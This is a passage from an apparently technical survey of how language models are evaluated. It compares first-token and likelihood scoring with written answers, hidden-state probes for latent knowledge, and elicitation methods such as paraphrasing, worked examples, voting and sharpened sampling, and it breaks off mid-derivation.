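Many evaluators read a model's answer from its token probabilities. In first-token scoring, they show the model a question with lettered options, calculate the probabilities for the first token of its reply, and count the most probable option letter as the answer. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), which scores the options by likelihood, lists two advantages of such methods: nobody has to extract an answer from a conversational reply, and repeated runs give the same score.

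First-token scoring assumes that the reply begins with the letter of the chosen answer. If the model would instead write "Sure! The answer is B", the evaluator is comparing the probabilities of replies that the model was unlikely to give. A letter at the start can also be misleading, since "A" may be the first word of "A possible answer could be C".

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often the first-token answers of six instruction-trained models differed from the answers in their written replies. They told each model to answer MMLU questions with only a single letter, let it write its reply, and used a trained classifier to identify the option it chose.

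| Model | Questions where the answers differ | Accuracy of written replies | Accuracy by first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

First-token scoring gave every model a lower accuracy than scoring its written answers did, though often by less than a percentage point. The two methods disagreed much more on individual questions. For Llama 2 7B, they gave different answers to half of the questions, although the accuracies differed by only six points. Similar accuracies are therefore weak evidence that first-token scoring captures what a model writes.

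Refusals caused some of the mismatches. Llama 2 7B refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" category, but first-token scoring still gave it a score there. On survey questions about public opinion, its written answers differed from its first-token answers up to 66% of the time. The prompt could also skew first-token scoring. When the prompt contained a sample question with the line "Answer: C", first-token scoring picked C for Llama 2 70B about 85% of the time, while the model's written answers were spread more evenly.

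*Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a second paper from the same group, found an even larger gap in Gemma 7B, which scored 50.8% on MMLU by its written replies and 30.2% by first token. Gemma tends to start its reply with "Answer:", so the letter comes later. Reading the letter at that later position made the scores somewhat more stable, but the written replies were still less sensitive to typos and option order. Written replies had no such advantage for Mistral 7B, whose first token usually agreed with its reply.

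### First-token scores in newer models

The problem persists in newer models, although they follow instructions better. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) tested eight instruction-trained models, including Llama 3.1 and Phi-4. It also tested a remedy in which the evaluator starts the model's reply with an answer stem, "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:", and reads the next token. The table shows the effect of this stem on MMLU. The first two columns of figures give the share of questions on which the most probable token in the whole vocabulary was an option letter.

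| Model | Letter is top token, no stem | Letter is top token, with stem | First-token accuracy, no stem | First-token accuracy, with stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5% | 99.3% | 63.1% | 68.4% |
| Qwen2 7B | 85.9% | 97.0% | 68.9% | 69.1% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 27.6% | 61.9% | 65.1% | 66.0% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.7% | 41.2% | 76.4% | 79.7% |

Without the stem, Llama 3.1 would have begun its answer with something other than a letter on nine out of ten questions. Comparing the small probabilities it gave the letters still produced an accuracy only five points lower than with the stem, so the ranking of improbable tokens can be quite informative. It was less informative for Gemma 2 9B, which scored only 33.9% without a stem and 72.1% with one. Adding an instruction to answer only with one of the options raised Gemma 2's score to 70.2%, so a format mismatch, rather than missing knowledge,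 explained much of its low score.

Cappelletti and colleagues describe the gains as consistent across models and datasets, though there were exceptions. On a test of moral judgment, the stem lowered Gemma 7B's accuracy from 77.5% to 64.3%. On three other tests, first-token accuracy with the stem often equalled or exceeded the accuracy of freely written replies. But two methods can have similar accuracy and still give different answers to many questions, as the results for Llama 2 7B show. A stem also changes the reply, so the score describes a model that has to answer immediately, which may not be how people use it.

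For a plain multiple-choice question in a suitable prompt, the most likely answer letter can always match the model's generated answer. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave three Qwen3 models short notes about 240 reading passages and a question on each passage. They compared the letter with the highest likelihood to the model's greedy answer. The two matched whenever the greedy answer contained an identifiable letter.

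This agreement disappeared when the task changed slightly. Guo and colleagues quoted the same kind of question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and then asked how many out of 100 readers would get it right, allowing only 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 as forecasts. On at least 95% of the items in one test, the Qwen3 models' most probable first token was a letter, because the models began by answering the quoted question. The five forecasts typically had a combined probability below two in a hundred million. Scoring software would still rescale their probabilities to add up to one and report a forecast.

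Guo and colleagues measured that forecast by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success receives a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. The average AUC was 0.49, no better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. When the reply began with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the average rose to 0.62, which is better than chance but still not good.

They then examined lm-polygraph, a software package that estimates a model's confidence in its own answer from the probability that it calls the answer "True". Here too, the Qwen3 models gave almost all their probability to tokens other than "True" and "False", and on the trivia questions of TriviaQA the package's score did slightly worse than chance (0.47). Dividing the probability of "True" by the total for "True" and "False" raised it to 0.86, but the same rescaling had not helped with the forecasts. A low total probability for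 the allowed answers is a warning sign, but only a comparison with real outcomes shows whether their relative probabilities are informative.

According to Guo and colleagues, *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that how the space before the answer letter is handled can change accuracy by up to 11% and alter the ranking of models. Guo and colleagues recommend checking the most probable token overall, and what the model goes on to write, before trusting a score.

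### Two models that change places

The scoring method can also decide which of two models looks better. *daVinci-LLM* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared base models on MMLU both by the likelihood of the correct option and by the answers the models generated after writing out their reasoning. OLMo-2-7B led Qwen-2.5-3B by 0.2 percentage points when scored by likelihood, but Qwen-2.5-3B led by 2.9 points with generated answers, even though it has less than half as many parameters.

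The first of these differences is too small to mean much, because with about 14,000 questions, each MMLU score has a margin of error of nearly a percentage point. It is safer to say that the models scored about the same by likelihood and that Qwen-2.5-3B was better at generating answers. Anyone who used the likelihood scores to choose a model for a chatbot would still be misled.

Qin, Liu and colleagues think that Qwen-2.5-3B had more question-and-answer text in its pretraining data and so had more practice at producing explicit answers. This is plausible, and it would mean that pretraining can teach the skill that Bondielli and colleagues attribute to instruction training. But Qwen's developers have not published the composition of the data, so the explanation is hard to check. The generated answers also included reasoning, while the likelihood scores did not, so Qwen-2.5-3B's advantage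 may come from better reasoning and have little to do with the question-and-answer format. Having both models generate answers without reasoning would help separate these explanations.

### Matching the score to the model

No likelihood score can track prompted accuracy well in small base models, because their prompted accuracy is close to chance and hardly varies. Statement ranking and the likelihood of hidden options can still indicate what such a model has learned before it can answer in the required format. Neither is a good basis for predicting how well a much larger model will answer, since statement accuracy in particular grows too slowly.

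For base models that can already answer by letter, option scoring with the options shown is the better predictor of prompted accuracy. It gives the model the same information as the prompted test, and its scores rise with model size at about the same rate. Models trained on different data can still rank differently when they have to write their answers, so a close result needs checking with generated text.

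For instruction-trained models, the most probable answer letter can match the written answer exactly if the evaluator uses the same prompt and reads the probabilities at the point where the model writes the letter. *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning with fables, notes that with greedy decoding the first generated token is the most probable option. This holds as long as the most probable token is one of the options. An answer stem makes that more likely but tests a slightly different reply. If the model tends to refuse or to begin with a sentence, only the written text shows what a user would receive.

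Measuring both ways also requires access to token probabilities. *MORABLES* could get the option letters' probabilities from GPT-4o because OpenAI's interface returned the 20 most probable tokens, which consistently included those letters. It could not get them from Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5 or the reasoning models it tested.

Likelihood can be the better choice when an evaluator wants a good ranking more than a prediction of what the model will say. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026) reports that scores based on the probabilities of a scientific hypothesis's own tokens ranked hypotheses better than asking a model to judge them, which also means that the scores and the prompted judgments disagreed.

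Reading the answer letter's probability instead of generating a full reply saves the least work when a model reasons before it answers. The evaluator has to read the probability after the reasoning, when the model has already generated nearly the whole reply.

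## Knowledge found inside the model but missing from its answers

Likelihood scores and prompted answers both depend on token probabilities. At every layer, the model represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, called a hidden state. It computes the next token's probabilities from the last layer's hidden state alone, so some information in earlier layers might never affect them. To look for this information, researchers train a classifier, called a probe, on the hidden states to predict, for example, whether an answer is correct. If the probe does better than every score based on token probabilities, either likelihood understates what the model knows or the probe has learned something that the model didn't know.

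### Knowledge as a ranking

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured likelihood scores and probes on the same scale. In their definition, a model knows a fact to the extent that it ranks right answers above wrong ones. For a question q and a scoring method S,

K = (number of pairs with S(q, right answer) > S(q, wrong answer)) / (number of all pairs),

where every right answer forms a pair with every plausible wrong one. K = 1 means that every right answer beats every wrong one, which they call perfect knowledge. The full definition averages K over different phrasings of the question, though their experiment used one phrasing for each.

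They compared four scores. The first is the likelihood of the answer given the question, and the second is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. The third, P(True), is the probability that the model judges a proposed answer correct when asked, here by replying "A" or "B" instead of "True" or "False". The fourth is a probe's estimate of the probability that the answer is correct. The first three scores are external because they use only token probabilities, while the probe's score is internal. A model has hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a significantly higher average K than every external one.

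One of their examples asks Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. With two right answers and four wrong ones, there are eight pairs:

| Answer | Likelihood | Geometric mean per token | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
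| BMW | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Likelihood ranks "Volvo" above every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" above none, so K is 3/8. P(True) gives "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score, and a tie doesn't count toward K. The probe ranks both right answers above all the wrong ones. Because K depends only on this order, the probe's K is 1, even though it gives every answer, including "Volvo Buses", less than a 50% chance of being correct.

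### What the probe found

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions with hard-to-guess answers, about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and had another language model grade them. In 64% of cases the samples did not include the gold answer, so they added it. They trained the probe on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly, pairing each correct answer with a wrong one sampled from the same model. They chose these questions so that the probe would learn to tell right answers from wrong ones rather than detect whether the model was familiar with the subject.

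The probe had a higher average K than any external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. The relative gap averaged 40%, equivalent to a K of 0.70 against one of 0.50, and ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. P(True) was always the best external score, so these models can often recognise answers that they are unlikely to write. The way the researchers collected candidates put answer likelihood at a disadvantage, because a gold answer that never appeared in 1,000 samples almost certainly has a low likelihood. But this can't explain the 40% gap, which is between the probe and P(True).

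For 56% of questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. The probe still ranked the gold answer above every wrong candidate on 9% of all questions where the model had never generated it. The figure was 7.2% when the researchers also required that the model had never generated the right answer in other words and that the gold answer's likelihood was below 1%. The probe therefore suggests that the model perfectly knows some facts that it would appear not to know at all if judged only by sampling.

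The form of the answers might explain part of this result. The gold answers came from Wikidata, and the correct answers in the probe's training set all matched Wikidata entries, while the model generated the wrong candidates. A probe that had partly learned what Wikidata entries look like would score the gold answer higher. Adding wrong Wikidata entries to the candidates would test this.

Gekhman and colleagues also used the probe to choose among the sampled answers. Average accuracy rose from 21.2% with greedy decoding to 23.7%, a relative gain of 12%. Choosing the answer with the highest likelihood gave 22.3%. Accuracy reached 32.0% when they added the gold answer to the list, but a user would have to know that answer already to do this. Gemma had the largest gap in K but gained only one percentage point, while Llama had the smallest gap and gained 3.3 points. A probe can rank most pairs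 of right and wrong answers to a question correctly and still choose a wrong answer if it scores that answer above every right one.

### Probes compared with prompted answers

On multiple-choice tests, the size of the gap depends heavily on the subject. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained two probes on the hidden state just before a model answers. One predicts the correct option and the other predicts the option that the model will choose. The table shows how much more accurate the first probe was than the model itself, in percentage points:

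| Test | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions) | +21.3 | +19.6 |
| BBQ-Age (stereotypes about age) | +9.3 | +29.3 |
| GSM8K with four options | +2.5 | +4.1 |
| MMLU, science and technology | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| ARC Challenge | 0.0 | +0.2 |

On the science tests, the probe found almost no knowledge that the models' answers didn't already reflect. The large gaps between the probe and the models' answers occur on tests with conventions that a probe can learn from the correct answers. For about half of the BBQ questions, the correct option is "undetermined" because the text doesn't contain the answer. Llama chose this option 13% to 27% of the time, depending on the topic, and the probe chose it 38% to 51% of the time. Park and colleagues suspect that models override what they know because they prefer to give definite answers. But a probe trained on BBQ questions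 can also learn how often "undetermined" is correct, and the model was not given that information.

Probes can also understate ability. On the multiple-choice version of GSM8K, the probe on Qwen was right 50.3% of the time, but Qwen solved 91.6% of the problems when it could write out a solution. The probe reads a hidden state from the start of the reply, which can't contain a result that the model has yet to work out.

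A model's answers can also conceal information that its token probabilities still contain. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked small models whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half contained one change that made them invalid. Qwen3-0.6B answered "YES" every time. The researchers then calculated the margin for each conclusion,

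m = log P(YES) − log P(NO).

With only these two replies allowed, the model answers "YES" whenever m is above zero. For every conclusion, m was above zero, but it tended to be higher for valid ones, with an AUC of 0.887 (guessing gives 0.5). Raising the cut-off from zero to about 2.93 increased accuracy from 50% to 81% on kinds of argument the researchers had not used to find it.

A probe on the same model reached an AUC of 0.964. On the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe reached 0.989 and the margin reached 0.980, so token probabilities contained nearly all the information the probe could find. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the model's output probabilities.

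That conclusion fits their own task better than *Inside-Out*. Moving a cut-off doesn't change the order of the answers, so a badly placed one can't explain why P(True) had a lower K than the probe. The tasks also differ. Villuri and colleagues put everything the model needs in the prompt, while Gekhman and colleagues test whether it can recall obscure facts. Token probabilities may capture a model's judgment about a text well but miss some of what it has stored about record labels.

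*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, October 2026) shows how much a probe can gain from its training examples alone. The study had four models classify user requests by whether they require outside information, whether they require processing such as arithmetic, and whether they change something in the world, such as by making a booking. The models saw four solved examples in the prompt, while the probes were trained on 1,600 labelled requests. The probes got all three labels right on 92.5% to 94.8% of the 920 test requests, compared with 54.4% to 69.5% for the prompted models.

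Choo and colleagues also trained classifiers on the text of the requests, without access to the four models, and the best was right 86.0% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B scored 68.0% when prompted and 94.0% with the probe, so 18 points of that 26-point difference could come from training on labelled text. The remaining eight points are better evidence that the hidden states contribute, as are the results on 220 requests with misleading wording, where the probes scored 58% to 62% and the text classifiers 36% to 39%. Choo and colleagues caution that other prompts might have led the models to give the same labels as the probes.

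### Whether the probe has learned the task itself

The main objection to probes is that their accuracy depends both on what the hidden state contains and on what the probe learns in training. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) summarises this criticism and adds that a probe can exploit superficial cues or find features that the model never uses. Suppose a hidden state contains the numbers 327 and 471 but not their sum. A powerful enough probe could learn to add them, so its success would not show that the model had computed the sum.

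Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) tested this possibility in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, using three-digit additions in Gemma 2 2B. Their probes predicted the first digit of the correct sum from the hidden state at the equals sign. In the deepest layers, they were more than 90% accurate on a set of problems that included many the model got wrong. Other probes could already read the digits of the two numbers at layer 5 with 88% to 100% accuracy, but probes for the sum did poorly until much deeper in the model. This suggests that the probes weren't doing the addition themselves, since they should then have succeeded as soon as the digits were available.

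This makes it likely that the model does at least part of the calculation. Sun and colleagues conclude only that the probes refine partial and noisy information about the right answer, not that the model has a clean copy of it. A simple linear regression probe failed at every layer, while a classifier with a separate output for each digit succeeded, so a failed probe is weak evidence that the information is missing.

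Researchers can also check whether a probe succeeds without the information it is supposed to use. Villuri and colleagues tested their probes only on logical structures absent from the training data. When they removed the premises, the AUC fell from 0.962 to 0.817, so much of the probe's success came from how plausible the conclusion sounded. But for invalid conclusions that only swapped who did what, the AUC fell from 0.915 to 0.592, so the probe clearly relied on the premises in those cases.

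In a stricter test, the 0.6-billion-parameter model received directions for a walk on a grid and had to judge whether the walk ended at a certain position. Each wrong position was the true end of another walk, so the position alone did not reveal the answer. On walks of four to six steps, the probe's AUC was only 0.58 even with 1,600 training examples, so the probe evidently could not work out the walks itself. On walks of two or three steps, its AUC was 0.70, compared with 0.59 for the margin. This suggests that the model had partly worked out the end position and that its output probabilities reflected only some of that information.

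Probes trained on freely written answers predicted correctness no better than ten visible features of those answers, including length, format and completeness. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the AUC was 0.947 for the visible features and 0.818 for the probe. Incorrect answers were often fragments, which can be recognised without looking inside the model. This is less of a problem for *Inside-Out*, which compares short names proposed for the same question, but its database entries could still have a recognisable form.

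A measure that uses no information about which answers are correct also avoids the objection. In *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how much a model's hidden state changes when the same question appears in another wording, format, context or language. They took the state just before the answer, removed the shift that a change of wording or language causes in all questions, and divided the remaining movement by the typical distance between the states for different questions of the same type. Stability is roughly 1 / (1 + d), where d is the result, so it is about 0.5 when the remaining movement equals that typical distance.

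When Qwen2.5-7B first answered a question correctly, it also answered new variations correctly 83.8% of the time if stability was high and 66.3% of the time if it was low. However, a more stable model can be less accurate. On mathematics, Gemma-3-1B had a stability of 0.68 and an accuracy of 2%, while Qwen2.5-32B had a stability of 0.57 and an accuracy of 76%. The link between stability and later accuracy might also arise because models represent common facts more consistently and answer questions about them more reliably. To show that hidden states add predictive information, stability would have to predict later errors better than the answer's likelihood under the original question does.

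### Whether the model can use what the probe finds

Even if the information is in the hidden state, later layers may not use it. A direct test is to change the state and see whether the answer changes. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, calculated the average difference between the hidden states of correct and incorrect options, then added this difference to the state of a wrong option. Gemma 2 9B chose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% after random changes of the same kind. Later layers therefore respond to the signal, but in most cases the model still did not choose the altered option.

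Dingeto also examined models after unlearning, which is training meant to remove specific knowledge. The same readout fell to the level he found for questions the model had never been able to answer. This is expected if the readout depends on the knowledge, but he accepts that light fine-tuning can restore some of what unlearning removes. A low readout therefore doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone.

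Park and colleagues tried to correct the models' answers. Their method changes the hidden state as little as possible so that the output of the probe for the model's choice matches that of the probe for the correct option. Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 56.7% to 73.5%, and Qwen's from 58.8% to 64.1%. These gains show that later layers can use the corrected state, but the correction comes from a probe trained on answers to the same test. If that probe had learned the test's conventions, the method would pass them on to the model. Probes trained on one test often gave little or no benefit on another. This would be expected if they had learned conventions, but it could also happen because different subjects use different parts of the hidden state.

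The largest improvement comes from Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They saved a model's hidden states as it wrote out its reasoning, then inserted them one at a time into a prompt that asked for an immediate answer, and recorded which ones made the model answer correctly. They subtracted half the average of the unsuccessful states from the average of the successful ones. Turning the prompt's last hidden state towards this difference raised average accuracy over 25 tasks from 46% to 85% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 52% to 86% for Qwen 2.5 7B. The models reached 69% and 77%, respectively, when they wrote out their reasoning.

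These figures do not show that the models knew 85% of the answers, because Mehrafarin and Konstas built every direction with the help of the gold answers, which they needed to decide which states were successful. On a yes-or-no question, some of the saved states will probably lead to the right word by luck. When the researchers averaged the directions over a task, so that they no longer depended on the individual question, accuracy was 46% for Llama and 50% for Qwen, no better than without any change. The experiment shows that a single hidden state can lead a model to the right answer, but not how to find that state without already having the answer.

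A more convincing test would use questions that the model gets wrong even though the probe ranks the right answer first. Researchers would try to correct these answers without using the answer key, for example with new prompts, and do the same for questions where the probe also ranks a wrong answer first. If the first group improved much more, the probe would have found information that the model can use. Fine-tuning is less suitable for this test because, like training a probe, it may teach the task.

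The result for the smallest model in Villuri and colleagues' study nearly meets this standard, though without the comparison group. Adding four solved examples to the prompt raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81.4%, almost exactly the accuracy reached by moving the cut-off, and the order of the margins changed little. With written reasoning, accuracy reached 90.2%, about the same as the probe's 89.8%. The examples seem to have let the model use a distinction that its token probabilities already contained. The reasoning result is harder to interpret because the model may have worked out the answers afresh.

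For 9% of the questions in *Inside-Out*, the probe ranked first a correct answer that the model never produced in 1,000 attempts. A follow-up test could rephrase these questions or add hints. If that brought out the correct answers more often than it did for other questions the model had always failed, the gap between the probe's rankings and the model's answers would reflect knowledge that the model can use.

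## Methods for drawing out a latent capability

Rewording a question is the mildest way to look for an ability that a model hasn't shown, because it adds no information and doesn't change the model's weights. Stronger methods include adding worked examples, letting the model write out its reasoning, choosing among many attempts, and training the model further. These usually take more effort or compute, and training can also teach the model something new. If likelihoods measured beforehand predicted which questions or models would benefit, evaluators could reserve the stronger methods for those.

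### Rewording the question

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, measured how much wording alone matters. GPT-4.1-mini paraphrased questions from four benchmarks, and the researchers discarded paraphrases that were nearly identical to the original or failed two automatic checks for a change of meaning. People who reviewed about 1,250 pairs agreed that both versions asked the same thing in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Thirteen models then answered with greedy decoding. These are the results for four of them on TruthfulQA:

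| Model | Original wording correct | Average over wordings | At least one wording correct | Every wording correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | 73.7% | 85.7% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 65.2% | 61.3% | 75.5% | 44.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 35.7% | 38.6% | 63.0% | 16.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 28.8% | 29.6% | 51.0% | 13.1% |

Average accuracy hardly changed, but many individual answers did. Qwen3 4B answered 63% of the questions correctly in at least one wording, but only 17% in every wording. A user couldn't reach 63% accuracy, because picking the wording that works requires knowing the answer. The model also gets several chances at each question, so lucky guesses and marking errors raise the 63% figure.

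Faghih and colleagues then tried a version that needs no answer key, in which the model writes its own paraphrases before it answers. On part of SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, the share of correct answers rose for six of seven models. For GPT-3.5 Turbo it rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but much of that gain came from guessing more often. Because the model declined far fewer questions, its share of wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 19% to 15%.

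Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, used rewording to sort errors into recoverable and persistent ones. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B factual questions, then repeated each question in up to 30 paraphrases, varying the instructions and decoding settings. They treated an error as recoverable if any of these conditions produced the right answer, and as persistent if none did and the model never said it was unsure. With ten paraphrases and instructions to give only an answer, 62% of errors were recoverable and 36% were persistent.

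Sorting errors into persistent and recoverable with about ten paraphrases agreed well with sorting them with all 30 (a kappa of about 0.8). Ten are therefore enough to classify most errors, but not to establish that a particular error is persistent, since more paraphrases can move an error from persistent to recoverable but not back. For recoverable questions, the median share of paraphrases that worked was only 17% for Gemma and 13% for Llama. If each paraphrase had an independent 13% chance of working, all ten would fail about a quarter of the time.

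Sorting errors into recoverable and persistent ones helped to predict which errors other methods could fix. On average, seven methods that look for errors using signs of the model's uncertainty corrected 29.5% of the recoverable errors they flagged and 3.9% of the persistent ones. A behavioural test that takes little compute can therefore predict gains from other forms of elicitation, at least for factual questions on these two models.

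It is less clear whether likelihood can also forecast which errors rewording will correct. Kim and colleagues compared the gold answer's log-likelihood after the original question with its log-likelihood after each paraphrase. The difference centred on zero for both kinds of error, which suggests that the paraphrases didn't give the answer away. But this comparison only measures the change in likelihood. An evaluator would need to check whether the gold answer is already more likely before rewording for recoverable errors than for the others.

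### Worked examples

Adding solved examples to a prompt makes replies in the same format, and with the same kind of reasoning, more probable. It costs only the extra tokens that the model has to read. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, measured the effect on base models by pass@20, the share of problems solved in at least one of 20 attempts. These are their five largest models, tested on GSM8K and on MedCalc, a set of more than 1,000 clinical calculations:

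| Base model | GSM8K, no examples | GSM8K, with examples | MedCalc, no examples | MedCalc, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 97.7% | 93.0% | 52.1% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 97.7% | 96.2% | 70.1% | 79.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.8% | 95.4% | 51.7% | 61.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.6% | 97.1% | 63.0% | 79.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 98.9% | 97.9% | 76.2% | 89.4% |

On MedCalc, examples raised every score by 9 to 20 percentage points. On GSM8K, where the models had little room to improve, three of the five did slightly worse with examples. An example can supply information as well as a format, so the MedCalc gains don't show that the models already had the ability. A model that sees how to calculate one clinical score may learn a formula it didn't know.

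Villuri and colleagues' study of logical arguments is better evidence of latent ability, and in that study likelihood did predict the gain. Solved examples raised the smallest model's accuracy almost exactly to the level predicted by moving the cut-off on its log-probabilities. The prediction worked because the model already ranked valid conclusions above most invalid ones and only its cut-off was wrong. Such a prediction would fail if the examples taught the model to distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones.

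### Reasoning before the answer

When a model reasons before answering, its accuracy depends on the whole range of reasoning it might write rather than on the probability of an immediate answer. The model must also generate extra text, which can be much longer than the answer. Faghih and colleagues tested six Qwen3 models with long reasoning switched on and off. On the original GSM8K questions, long reasoning raised accuracy from 62.7% to 84.0% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and from 94.2% to 95.4% for the 32-billion-parameter model.

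The two modes had different numbers of usable questions, which could bias the comparison. But the smallest model would still have gained more than nine points from reasoning even if every missing question had been counted as wrong with reasoning and right without it. On SimpleQA, however, Qwen3 8B was right on 3.0% of questions without long reasoning and 2.3% with it. A model can't work out an obscure date it never stored the way it can work out a sum.

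The likelihood of an immediate answer is a poor predictor of gains from written reasoning, because the answer may not be determined until the model has written most of that reasoning. It is easier to predict which types of task will benefit, using knowledge of what each task requires rather than likelihood. Arithmetic should benefit, while recall of isolated facts mostly shouldn't.

### Choosing among many attempts

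Sampling many replies doesn't change the model's distribution, so any gain depends on how the evaluator picks one. If a program can check the answers, accuracy approaches pass@k, the probability that at least one of k replies is correct. Without a checker, the evaluator can use majority voting, which picks the most common final answer. A hundred attempts take about a hundred times as much compute as one.

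With enough attempts, voting selects the final answer with the highest total probability. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 40% and six wrong ones have 10% each. A single attempt is usually wrong, but a large vote is almost always right. If one wrong answer, a popular misconception, has 45% instead, a large vote is almost always wrong, although a single attempt is still right 40% of the time. Voting therefore improves accuracy most when errors are spread across many different answers.

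Faghih and colleagues found a similar effect with paraphrases. On GSM8K, Qwen3 4B averaged 85.6% accuracy across wordings, and taking its most common answer across them raised this to 90.7%. But it scored 90.8% on the original questions, so the vote only recovered the accuracy lost to paraphrasing. Selection helped less with obscure facts. In *Inside-Out*, choosing the most likely of 1,000 sampled answers raised average accuracy by only about one point over greedy decoding.

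To predict a gain from voting, an evaluator needs to know how the right answer's total probability compares with that of each wrong answer. The evaluator can estimate this from a moderate number of graded samples, but not from the likelihood of one gold solution, which doesn't measure how the model's errors are spread across wrong answers.

### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

Likelihood can also guide the sampling itself. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, raise the probability of every complete response to a power α and rescale the results so that they add up to one:

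π(y | q) = P(y | q)^α / Σ P(y′ | q)^α.

With α = 4, a response that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. The model's weights don't change, but it produces its more probable responses more often.

Lowering the temperature, the familiar way to make outputs less random, sharpens the choice of each token separately. This can produce a different response from sharpening the distribution over whole responses. Suppose only one response begins with A, with probability 0.40, and three begin with B, with probability 0.20 each. With α = 2, lowering the temperature gives A and B weights of 0.40² and 0.60², so the response begins with A 31% of the time. Sharpening whole responses gives them weights of 0.40² and 3 × 0.20², so it begins with A 57% of the time. Sharpening whole responses favours an opening that leads to one very probable response over an opening that leads to several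 less probable ones.

Nobody can calculate the sum over all responses, so Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio between two responses' probabilities. The program writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random position in the text so far and rewrites everything after it. It replaces the old version y with the new version y′ with probability

min(1, [P(y′ | q)^α × r(y | y′)] / [P(y | q)^α × r(y′ | y)]),

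where r(y′ | y) is the probability of the rewrite that turns y into y′. The r terms correct for the fact that some versions are easier to reach by rewriting than others. After ten attempted rewrites, the program adds the next block and repeats the process. For solutions of average length on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, this generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, trace much of the waste to the random choice of positions, because sharpening mainly matters at a few points where the model is undecided.

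Karan and Du compared the method with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, which they used to train the same models on mathematics problems. HumanEval tests programming, and GPQA consists of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Model and method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
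| Sharpened sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| After GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, ordinary sampling | 40.0% | 21.3% | 27.3% |
| Low temperature | 47.8% | 58.5% | 29.3% |
| Sharpened sampling | 50.8% | 73.2% | 36.4% |
| After GRPO | 40.6% | 13.4% | 35.9% |

The gain over ordinary sampling is large, but for Qwen on MATH500, low temperature alone accounts for 19 of the 25 points, without extra computation. Sharpening whole responses added the other six. Some of the comparisons with GRPO are also close. On HumanEval, sharpening beats GRPO by six of 164 problems with Qwen. Its lead is much larger with Phi, partly because GRPO made that model worse at programming.

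Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, worked out when sharpening helps. Let A be the probability that a sharpened sample is correct. The odds of a correct response are

A / (1 − A) = Σ P(y | q)^α over correct responses / Σ P(y | q)^α over wrong responses.

Taking the logarithm and differentiating with respect to α gives

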